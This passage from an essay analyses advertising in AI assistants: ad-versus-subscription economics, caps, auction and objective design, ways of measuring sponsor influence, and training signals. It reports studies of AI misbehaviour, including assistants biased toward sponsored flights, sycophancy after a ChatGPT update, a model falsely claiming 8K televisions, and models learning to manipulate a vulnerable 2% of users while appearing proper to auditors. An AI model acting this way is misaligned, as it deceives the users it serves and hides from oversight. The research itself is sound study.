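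OpenAI has promised to always offer a paid tier without ads, but not to keep every currently ad-free tier that way, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted that the company had left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post from the Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers become the customers with the real money, so developers end up serving them instead of users. Advertisers aren't yet OpenAI's main source of money, since about 94% of its revenue came from other sources even at the holiday peak. The argument fits the free plan better, because its users bring in little except ad income.

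Critics have suggested ways to make the promise harder to break. The NYU Stern Center wants regular independent audits, a ban on paid influence over answers, and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the models. Hitzig proposed a board of independent experts and users' representatives whose decisions would bind OpenAI. She cited Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts, though she acknowledged that people have questioned its effectiveness. Her board would decide which conversations OpenAI could use to target ads, which policy changes counted as significant and what the company had to tell users. To keep answers independent of ads, the board would also need to see how OpenAI trains its models and chooses between them.

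## Would users be better off with fewer ads or with subscriptions?

Audits and independent boards could make an ad-funded assistant more trustworthy, but users could also avoid the influence of ads by paying for the assistant themselves. Whether users would be better off without ads depends on what they would use instead. Some would buy a subscription, some would use a weaker free service, and some would go without an assistant.

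### Annoying to viewers, valuable to sellers

The same question arose with television decades earlier. Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, treated ads as a nuisance to viewers but a benefit to sellers with new products to announce. Ideally, a station would show an ad whenever the seller's benefit from reaching a viewer outweighs the viewer's annoyance. In practice, it shows the number of ads that earns it the most.

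Suppose five sellers would pay 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 cents to reach a viewer, and the station charges them all the same price. It earns the most by charging 6 cents and showing three ads, however much the ads annoy her, as long as she keeps watching. But if we weigh the value of each ad to its seller against her annoyance, the station should show all five when each ad annoys her by 1 cent and only two when each annoys her by 7 cents.

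A market can therefore have too few ads as well as too many. Stations hold back ads to keep the price up, and they also cut ads to win viewers from each other. Several European countries capped television advertising. Britain, for example, limited private channels to an average of seven minutes an hour. But Anderson and Coate knew of no government that subsidised television advertising.

When TV stations can also charge viewers, they show fewer ads. But if the number of programmes stays the same, viewers are worse off, because they pay more for the subscription than seeing fewer ads is worth to them. However, subscriptions can pay for programmes that ads alone wouldn't support.

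In this model, a station takes annoyance into account only if it drives viewers away. The risk of losing viewers limits boring commercials fairly well because people notice them, but it doesn't limit steering by an AI assistant that users don't notice.

### Would people rather pay?

People seem to dislike fees much more than ads. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. When the extension cut the share of ads in their feeds by 82%, they spent only 6% more time on the site. The researchers then simulated a Facebook funded by subscriptions. It earned about as much as the ad-funded version, but users were worse off because many left to avoid the fee. When the simulation let people choose between ads and a fee, about 17% paid to remove the ads.

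The simulation relies on the strong assumption that people would pay only 5% as much to keep Facebook as they said they would need to be paid to give it up for four weeks. Someone who wanted $40 to leave would therefore pay only $2 to stay. This assumption probably explains much of the case against subscriptions. The simulation also holds the quality of Facebook's content constant, so it can't show what would happen if ads changed an assistant's answers.

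### How ads can pay for a better free plan

Ji and colleagues modelled a single company that sells access to an assistant. For each plan, it chooses the quality of the responses q, the ad intensity α (from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum) and the price T. Supplying quality q costs q²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. Users differ in how much they value quality, θ, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user's gain is

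θ · q · (1 − δα) − T

where δ is the share of quality that ads destroy at full intensity. They might do this by distorting recommendations, or by making users too wary to tell the assistant what it needs to know. Each user also brings in advertising income of

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

where r measures what ads earn whatever the quality, and λ how much more they earn when the assistant is better. The company can't tell who values quality highly, so it has to design plans that lead users to sort themselves.

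With subscriptions alone, the company gives the lower half of users nothing useful. Suppose, for example, that a moderate user pays $10 for a standard plan, which is all it is worth to her. A heavy user would value that plan at $20 and the premium plan at $30. Buying the standard plan would leave him $10 better off, so the company can't charge him more than $20 for premium. Now suppose the company adds a $2 basic plan for a light user, which the moderate user would value at $4. To keep her from switching, it must cut the standard price to $8, and then the premium price to $18. It gains $2 from the light user but loses $4 from the other two, so it offers him nothing. If advertisers would pay $5 to reach him, the basic plan is worth offering as long as it costs less than $3 to run.

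The company can also put ads in the standard plan. If the ads make the plan a fifth less valuable, it is worth $8 to the moderate user and $16 to the heavy user. The company then charges $8 for it. The heavy user would gain only $8 by switching down, so the company can raise the premium price to $22. He pays $2 more for the same ad-free plan. That offsets the $2 the company loses on the standard plan, and the company keeps all the advertising income.

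In the full model, moderate users are usually worse off too, because the cheaper plans they could switch to have also become worse. With the settings from one of Ji and colleagues' comparisons, where full ads reduce quality by 60%, the formulas divide users as follows.

| Users, from those who value quality least | With subscriptions alone | With ads and subscriptions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
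| First 25% | Nothing useful | Nothing useful | None |
| Next 25% | Nothing useful | A cheap plan with full ads | Gain |
| Next 17% | A plan without ads | A better or cheaper plan with full ads | Gain |
| Next 18% | A plan without ads | A weaker plan with some ads | Loss |
| Top 15% | A plan without ads | The same plan for 5–8% more | Loss |

Users as a group are about 17% worse off in this case, although the company gains more than they lose. More people get a useful assistant, and those who already had one pay for part of it.

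The benefit to light users depends on λ, the assumed link between better answers and more valuable ads. Without that link, the company would still show ads to the lower half of users but give them nothing useful in return. The higher premium price depends on the company having a monopoly, because a rival selling a similar plan for $20 would stop it from charging $22. Assistants do have rivals, and in April an article from the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) described the market as "still too unsettled for anyone to commit fully to a single provider". Ji and colleagues' check on competition doesn't predict what prices rivals would set.

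The model also compares showing ads with giving light users nothing. ChatGPT had a free tier without ads for more than three years, probably in part because free users can become subscribers. Without ads, many people would more likely get a reduced free plan than none.

### Caps and bans

The R Street Institute's *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake* makes the general case against restrictions, which is that advertising lets people use services such as Google Search for free. That is a good argument against a ban, but Ji and colleagues found that a moderate limit can serve users better than a ban or no limit. In their example, consumer surplus is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum intensity.

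The cap makes the cheaper plans more useful while leaving enough advertising income to fund them. Because those plans are better, the company also has to offer premium users a better deal. Tightening the cap much further makes users worse off, because the company stops supplying useful service to most of the lower half. In this example, a strict cap is worse than a ban.

But the example is extreme, since full ads reduce the assistant's quality by 90%, and even ads at the best cap reduce it by 70%. In cases like the one in the table, where some users still get nothing useful, tightening the cap slightly makes users as a group worse off. So a regulator couldn't choose a cap without knowing how much the ads reduce quality and how much service they fund.

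A regulator would also have to decide what to cap. In the model, ad intensity covers everything that makes the assistant less useful, including distorted advice. A rule allowing one ad for every five replies would reduce clutter but wouldn't stop a sponsor from influencing the answers. Ji and colleagues note that disclosure and separation rules might instead reduce the damage done by a given amount of advertising.

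### When users believe the ads

Ji and colleagues assume that people know what each plan is worth to them. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) studies platforms where some users trust ads too much.

Suppose a gadget is worth $20 to half of all people and nothing to the rest. An ad makes it look right to everyone it suits, but also to a quarter of those it doesn't. Someone who thinks it looks right then has an 80% chance of being correct. A sophisticated user knows this and will pay up to $16, while a naive user who thinks the ad never misleads will pay up to $20. If the gadget costs $6 to make and three-quarters of users are naive, its maker earns more by charging $20 than $16. At that price, naive buyers lose $4 each on average.

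In the full model, people can buy different amounts, so sophisticated users lose too, because they pay the higher price. Acemoglu and colleagues found that both sophisticated and naive users can end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. An ad-free subscription makes this worse because it separates the two groups, and the platform can then target the naive users with heavy advertising. Competition doesn't solve the problem either, because even sellers of identical products can raise their prices if ads persuade different people that different brands suit them.

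In this model, a tax on digital advertising revenue can help users, but a total ban isn't the best policy because the ads contain some information. In Ji and colleagues' model, however, anything that makes ads less profitable also gives providers less reason to serve light users well. Whether a tax helps would therefore depend on whether deception or poor access is the bigger problem.

Acemoglu and colleagues had in mind social media and video services, which don't tell people whether an advertised gadget is right for them. An AI assistant can tell them directly above the ad. An answer independent of the sponsor could make a naive user behave like a sophisticated one, which would remove much of the profit from misleading her. If the sponsor could also influence the answer, she would have even more reason to be overconfident.

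### Rivals with different business models

Competition could also produce too little ad funding. *Digital Business Models and Quality Investment* (Allain, Bourreau and Darlas, 2025) models two platforms that each choose whether to charge users or advertisers. If reaching a user is worth less to advertisers than the annoyance it causes, both platforms charge users, which is best for all users. If it is worth slightly more, users would prefer at least one platform to be ad-funded, but both still charge users. People can't see how many ads a platform carries before they join, so an ad-funded platform shows too many, which makes ad funding less profitable.

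In the model, a subscription platform also invests more in quality than an ad-funded one if a user who is undecided about joining values the service more than advertisers value that user. ChatGPT's ads bring in far less per user than a Go subscription does, so subscriptions probably give OpenAI a stronger reason to improve its answers, though this could change if advertisers start paying much more.

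*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models the decision of whether to show an ad one question at a time. In the model, showing an ad affects both current income and the chance that the user will come back or subscribe. Stronger outside competition makes showing ads less worthwhile.

### What subscriptions reward

Subscriptions reward an assistant's owner for renewals, which don't always mean the assistant is useful. A subscriber might renew because the assistant saves her a day of work each month, because it always agrees with her, or because she forgot to cancel. The owner receives the same fee in each case. ChatGPT didn't yet have ads when a 2025 update made it flatter users.

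Flat fees also make light users more profitable. If two people each pay $20 a month, and one costs $4 to serve and the other $25, the company makes money only on the first. It therefore has little reason to prolong idle conversations, but it also has a reason to cut people off while they are doing something useful. OpenAI has been testing a shared allowance that could make heavy users reach their limits sooner, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* (2026).

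A company that sells subscriptions also needs to withhold something from people who don't pay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026) reported that when OpenAI made free text chats unlimited in August, it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a new option for more reliable answers. A wrong answer about a tax form can be as costly for a free user as for a subscriber.

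These incentives can all make an assistant worse, but none of them rewards the owner for sending a user to a particular seller, which is the main advantage of subscriptions.

### The choice ChatGPT offers

ChatGPT users can accept ads, pay for an ad-free plan such as Plus, or turn ads off on the free plan and get fewer messages. The last option has become less attractive. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, reported that OpenAI was ending the text limit for free accounts, but people who turn ads off still get fewer messages. Limits remained on images, voice and some other features.

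This probably means both that ads are paying for wider access, as OpenAI says, and that OpenAI is making users give up more to refuse them. But OpenAI hasn't published what the free plan costs to run or how much of that ads cover, and cheaper computing could also explain the change.

The price of avoiding ads is a poor guide to what the ads earn. OpenAI could replace its ad income by charging an average of about 21 cents a month per weekly user, but its cheapest paid plan costs $8 and still has ads. One reason for the gap is that some users, such as Americans who shop online, are worth far more to advertisers than most users. Payment fees would also take up much of a 21-cent charge. And a very cheap ad-free plan would tempt Plus subscribers to switch down, which is the main problem in Ji and colleagues' model.

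The number of people who accept ads isn't a reliable measure of whether they benefit. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that people prefer an ad-supported plan partly because it looks like a compromise between free service and a full subscription. A company can make a plan more popular by changing the options on either side of it.

Someone who asks ChatGPT three questions a day loses little by turning ads off. A student who uses it as a tutor every evening and can't afford a subscription would lose much more, so a labelled ad under each answer is probably a good deal for her. That would quickly change if ads affected the answers. In the earlier desk lamp example, one steered purchase costs the user $20, eight times what ChatGPT's ads bring in from the average weekly user in a year.

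## What should an ad-funded assistant be optimised to do?

Whether ads affect that student's answers depends on how the assistant's owner weighs her interests against its own income. The owner could have the assistant answer solely in the user's interest and choose a separate ad afterwards. It could have the assistant maximise user value plus revenue, with a weight on revenue. Or it could accept advertisers' money only where the answer is no worse than it would be without ads.

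### Adding up user value and revenue

A weighted sum scores each possible answer as

user value + w · revenue

where w is how much a dollar of revenue counts compared with a dollar of value to the user. In the desk lamp example, lamp A gives the user $40 and pays nothing, while lamp B gives her $20 and pays $10. A scores 40 and B scores 20 + 10w, so the assistant recommends B only if w is above 2. The owner would have to count its own income more than twice as heavily as the user's benefit, and few owners would defend that.

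But if B were a better lamp that gave her $38, any w above 0.2 would be enough for the assistant to recommend it. An owner could count the user's interests almost four times as heavily as its own and still steer her to the worse lamp. She would lose only $2, and she would have to try both lamps to notice. As w rises, the first recommendations to be distorted are therefore those between options that are almost equally good for the user.

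To see how the losses add up, suppose 100 people each ask for a product, the sponsor pays $10 each time, and the gap between the best product and the sponsored one is spread evenly from $0 to $40 across the 100 people.

| Weight on revenue (w) | Answers changed | Average loss per changed answer | Users' total loss | Owner's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | $1 | $5 | $50 |
| 1 | 25 | $5 | $125 | $250 |
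| 2 | 50 | $10 | $500 | $500 |

The top row is the best case for a weighted sum. Users lose $5 in total and the owner gets $50, which could pay for a lot of free service. But nothing keeps the weight at 0.2. Raising it to 1 would multiply revenue by five and users' losses by twenty-five, yet most people would get the same answer as before, and the others would lose only $5 on average.

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an objective that combines platform revenue and user utility. A neural network sets the prices advertisers pay to strengthen their brands inside the model, and these prices discourage changes that would make the response much worse. This is better than ignoring users, but how well it protects them depends on how their utility is measured and how much weight it gets.

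An outsider can sometimes estimate from a model's behaviour how much weight it gives to each party's interests. Wu and colleagues did this for the customer and the website in the flight experiment. They estimated that Gemini 3 Pro put a weight of 2.57 on the customer's interests and 0.01 on the website's. The two weights are in different units, so their ratio isn't an exchange rate in dollars. For Grok-3 without reasoning, they estimated a weight of 229 on the website's interests, but the model nearly always chose the sponsored flight, which probably left too little variation for a sensible estimate.

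### Counting everyone's gains

A weight of 1 treats a dollar the same whether it goes to the user or the owner. This is close to maximising total surplus, but it leaves out sellers' profits. In the table, this weight produces the best combined result, with the owner gaining $250 and users losing $125. An assistant can therefore maximise the combined gain while making its users worse off. Ji and colleagues also point out that a cap on ads can help users without raising total welfare.

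The money an assistant earns by changing its recommendations might come back to users as free service, but only if the assistant's owner spends it that way, and the shopper who got the wrong lamp may not be the one who benefits. A labelled ad under the answer could raise some of the same money without changing the recommendation.

Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, try to build protection for the answer into the auction itself. Their system writes an answer a piece at a time, and each piece can draw on an ad or on unsponsored text, such as a Wikipedia page. An ad can enter only if its bid per click is at least

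r = f(q₀) / q

where q is the ad's relevance, q₀ is the relevance of the unsponsored text, and f(q₀) is the value that the designer assigns to that text. This minimum bid is called a reserve price. It rises when the unsponsored text is better and falls when the ad is more relevant.

They tested the system on the question of what to visit in Hawaii and set f(q₀) to 2q₀^0.8. The unsponsored text had a relevance of 0.80, so its value was about 1.67, which gives these reserve prices for the first sentence.

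| Advertiser | Relevance | Bid | Reserve price | Can enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay (places to stay) | 0.67 | 3 | 2.50 | Yes |
| SunWing (airline) | 0.62 | 3 | 2.70 | Yes |
| WanderBite (restaurants) | 0.61 | 2 | 2.74 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 1 | 2.84 | No |
| NovaSkin (skin care) | 0.49 | 2 | 3.41 | No |

The rule does some good. An earlier auction by Hajiaghayi and colleagues put an ad in each of the answer's three sentences, including one for NovaSkin. Han and Dai's version used about two ads when it allowed repeats, and left room for a sentence about a palace and a museum.

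However, an advertiser can still overcome the reserve by bidding enough. If NovaSkin bid 3.50, it could enter an answer about where to go in Hawaii while being no more useful to a tourist. And because Han and Dai assume that relevance is proportional to the click rate, an ad that gets more clicks faces a lower reserve, even if it gets them by misleading people.

Their measure of social welfare also shows that maximising total surplus does little to protect the user. It adds the advertisers' value to the value of the unsponsored text. If every sentence were unsponsored and as relevant as the first, the answer would score about 5.0. The version with repeats scored 5.90, of which unsponsored sentences contributed only about 1.4. Replacing two-thirds of the answer with ads therefore raises the score, because the airline and the rental company gain more than the text was worth. However, the formula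 leaves out any useful information in the ads, such as the mention of volcanoes, rainforests and beaches in the sample TropicStay sentence.

### Taking money only when the answer is no worse

A stricter rule would ignore the advertiser's gains when choosing the answer. The assistant could recommend a sponsored lamp only if it gave the user at least $40 of benefit, as lamp A does. Lamp B gives the user only $38, so the assistant couldn't recommend it however much its maker offered. The simplest way to apply this rule is to choose the product first and then collect a commission if its seller pays one.

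This may work well for both the user and the owner when different shops sell identical products. For most products, though, the owner can only estimate what each one is worth to the user. If its estimates can be wrong by $5, a lamp worth $36 to the user can pass as no worse than one worth $40. Having many sponsors makes such a mistake more likely. If twenty sponsored lamps are all slightly worse than A, and each has an independent one in ten chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

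The owner also controls the unsponsored option that ads are compared with, and it has less reason to improve that option if it earns money when ads can easily match it. If it spends less on finding good unsponsored products, the best one it finds might be worth $30 to the user, and a sponsored lamp worth $32 would then pass. Han and Dai's rule has the same weakness. If the relevance of the unsponsored text fell from 0.80 to 0.50, WanderBite's reserve price would drop from 2.74 to 1.88, and its bid of 2 would be high enough for its ad to be included.

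### Answering first and choosing the ad separately

Choosing answers solely for the user's benefit avoids most of these problems. The assistant's owner still has to guess what the user would like, and will often guess wrong, but this goal gives it no reason to err in favour of advertisers. The owner also doesn't have to decide how much revenue would justify recommending a slightly worse lamp.

OpenAI's promise of answer independence commits it to this approach, but advertising could still influence answers through training or product tests, even if the ad system is kept separate.

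The separate ad still needs its own objective. OpenAI's stated aim of serving both advertisers and users amounts to choosing ads by a weighted sum of their interests. This is much less worrying than writing answers that way, because a poor ad leaves the answer intact. A reserve price, or minimum bid, also makes more sense for a separate ad than inside an answer. If seeing an ad causes each user 2 cents' worth of annoyance and 1% of viewers click, the owner could refuse bids below $2 a click. OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click, so a $2 minimum would probably exclude few of them.

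The main cost is lost income, because neither lamp maker can buy the recommendation and an honest answer may make the ad below it less effective. If that income would have paid for free access, some users lose too. The loss should shrink as computing gets cheaper, since Ji and colleagues find that this supports better service with fewer ads and leaves users and the owner at least as well off. For advice that people can't easily check, a separate ad seems the safest choice.

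### Measuring whether an ad informed or persuaded

The three views of advertising suggest different tests of what an ad did. On the informative view, the test is whether the user learned something that improved her decision. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that could help measure this. A shopper scores −1 for buying something that fails her main requirement and 0 for buying nothing. If the product meets the requirement, her score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. Someone who pays $80 for a lamp when the cheapest suitable one is $60 scores 0.75. If she learns something that leads her to buy the cheaper lamp instead, her score rises to 1.

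This works when the requirement is clear, such as 8K resolution for a television. But it leaves out everything else the shopper cares about, so a lamp gets no credit for being beautiful. Counting facts instead would also be a mistake, because the flight models made no false statements about the flights, yet many still left out the price or the sponsorship.

The persuasive view suggests telling the user about the sponsorship and letting her choose again. When Salvi and colleagues did this, some persuaded readers gave up their books. Those who kept theirs had not necessarily chosen well. A reader who knows that a publisher paid may still believe the assistant's lukewarm description of a rival book, and another who dislikes ads might reject a book she would have loved. A better test would also show the reader the answer she would have received without the sponsor.

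On the complementary view, a good ad makes the product more enjoyable, so the buyer should still be happy after using it. Returns and regret measure this more directly than ratings given at the end of a conversation. Liang and colleagues compared two shopping assistants in an online study with 200 people. They trained one on the kind of rating a shopper gives right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulated shopper saw how the purchase turned out. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether their product met the requirement, rated it again, and could return what they had bought.

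| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the choice (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An owner who looked only at the first row would have thought the assistants were equally good. But regret is a better measure in this experiment than it would be in daily life, because the researchers told every buyer whether the product was suitable. Real buyers may never find out that a vitamin pill did nothing or that a better lamp existed. They also keep things because returning them is a nuisance. Salvi and colleagues found that persuasion changed which book people picked without making them value it less, so a low regret rate doesn't show that buyers weren't steered.

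Qiu and Mei define commercial influence by comparing an assistant's answers with and without a sponsor, a comparison that is useful under all three views. They say outsiders should be able to tell that someone intervened, estimate what would have happened otherwise, and discount or reverse the effect. They expect this to get harder as advertisers move from placing product names to changing how the assistant frames a subject, what the user does next and eventually what she wants. An auditor can search answers for a brand name, but would find it much harder to show that someone came to care about designer lamps because of a year of conversations.

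The flight experiment offers a way to measure framing. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so a neutral assistant should describe the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time, which is clear evidence of bias. A model below 50% could still be biased, because the sponsored flight cost more and should have looked worse in most comparisons.

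That test used another model to judge the tone of each reply. Maier and colleagues cite research in which the best AI judge's agreement with human raters (1 is perfect agreement) was roughly 0.65 to 0.70 on factual questions and below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. Judging whether a description sounds a little too warm takes interpretation, so automated checks are probably least reliable for the subtlest steering.

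The measures also disagree with each other, as four versions of a conversation about a dim desk show.

| What the assistant does | Does she learn a useful fact? | Would her choice survive disclosure? | Does she keep the lamp? | Same answer without a sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a sponsor's new lamp that suits her best | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Praises a sponsor's worse lamp | No | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | No |
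| Plays down a better rival | No | Probably | Probably | No |
| Suggests a lamp out of a habit learned in training, when moving the desk would do | No | Nothing to disclose | Probably | Yes |

The last column gives the same result for the helpful ad and two kinds of steering, and a reassuring result for an assistant that tells everyone to buy something. The first column distinguishes the helpful ad from the other cases, but it is the hardest to measure because someone has to know what the user needed.

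### Can anyone observe what a user gains?

The most serious objection to any objective that includes user value is that a conversation may not show how well the user was served. In Li's headphones example, the slanted question left a shopper who cared most about sound with the comfortable pair, which gave her 0.53 on Li's scale when she could have had 0.76. A shopper who cared most about comfort would have had an identical conversation, ending in the same recommendation, but for her the comfortable pair was the better one, by 0.80 to 0.53. Li could tell that the first shopper had done badly only because the test had fixed her preferences in advance.

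Li also points out that Han and Dai's measure of quality, an answer's similarity to an unsponsored one, doesn't show how much a person benefits. Replacing "lamp A" with "lamp B" hardly changes the text, but it may matter to the person buying the lamp. Han and Dai accept that the field needs richer measures, and mention factual accuracy and user engagement as possible ones. Engagement would be a poor choice because it is a poor guide to whether a service is useful.

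The objection is strongest against the weighted sum, which requires an owner to estimate how much each answer benefits the user and weigh that against a known payment. An owner under pressure will find it easier to revise the estimate than the payment. Randomised tests are less demanding. An owner could randomly give shoppers an assistant with or without sponsors, then ask an independent team to check a sample of purchases from each group against what the shoppers said they needed. This could show whether one group did worse on average, though not which individuals lost out.

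### What to keep out of training

The model that writes the answers should not be post-trained on clicks, purchases or ad income. A company that wants to train on them already has a proven method. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train a model that rewrites advertisers' text. Meta took pairs of past ads that differed only in their wording, trained a second model to predict which would get more clicks, and then trained the rewriting model to produce text that the second model scored highly. In a ten-week test with almost 35,000 US advertisers, the click rate was 6.7% higher than with a model that had only learned to imitate good ads.

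This is reasonable for text that everyone knows is an ad. But the researchers measured what advertisers gained, not whether the people who clicked were glad they had. They used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which they say are too rare to give a clear signal. The same method applied to an assistant's answers would reward any wording that led to a click, whether by explaining a product well or by making a reader anxious. El and Zou's small models produced a few more invented claims after training on simulated sales.

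Immediate ratings reward an assistant for raising a shopper's hopes, even though they seem more innocent because they come from users. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a model trained on such ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while a model trained on outcomes said that none of the options had it. Training on outcomes works because describing a television more favourably doesn't improve it. But it requires a good simulation of what happens after the purchase, which is easier to build for a television than for a pension.

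A model trained on user ratings can also learn to manipulate a small minority of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An auditor who tested 100 randomly chosen accounts would expect to find the problem in only two. If the reward were purchases, the vulnerable users might be compulsive shoppers or people short of rent.

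Training should also leave out time spent and return visits, because a user may come back to an assistant that helped her or to one that left the job half done. Excluding all these signals loses some information, since a purchase that someone keeps for a year is better evidence of her needs than a guess from the conversation. The owner could still use returned purchases, complaints and delayed ratings to check a finished model. These measures are more trustworthy if the model has never been able to learn how to improve them.
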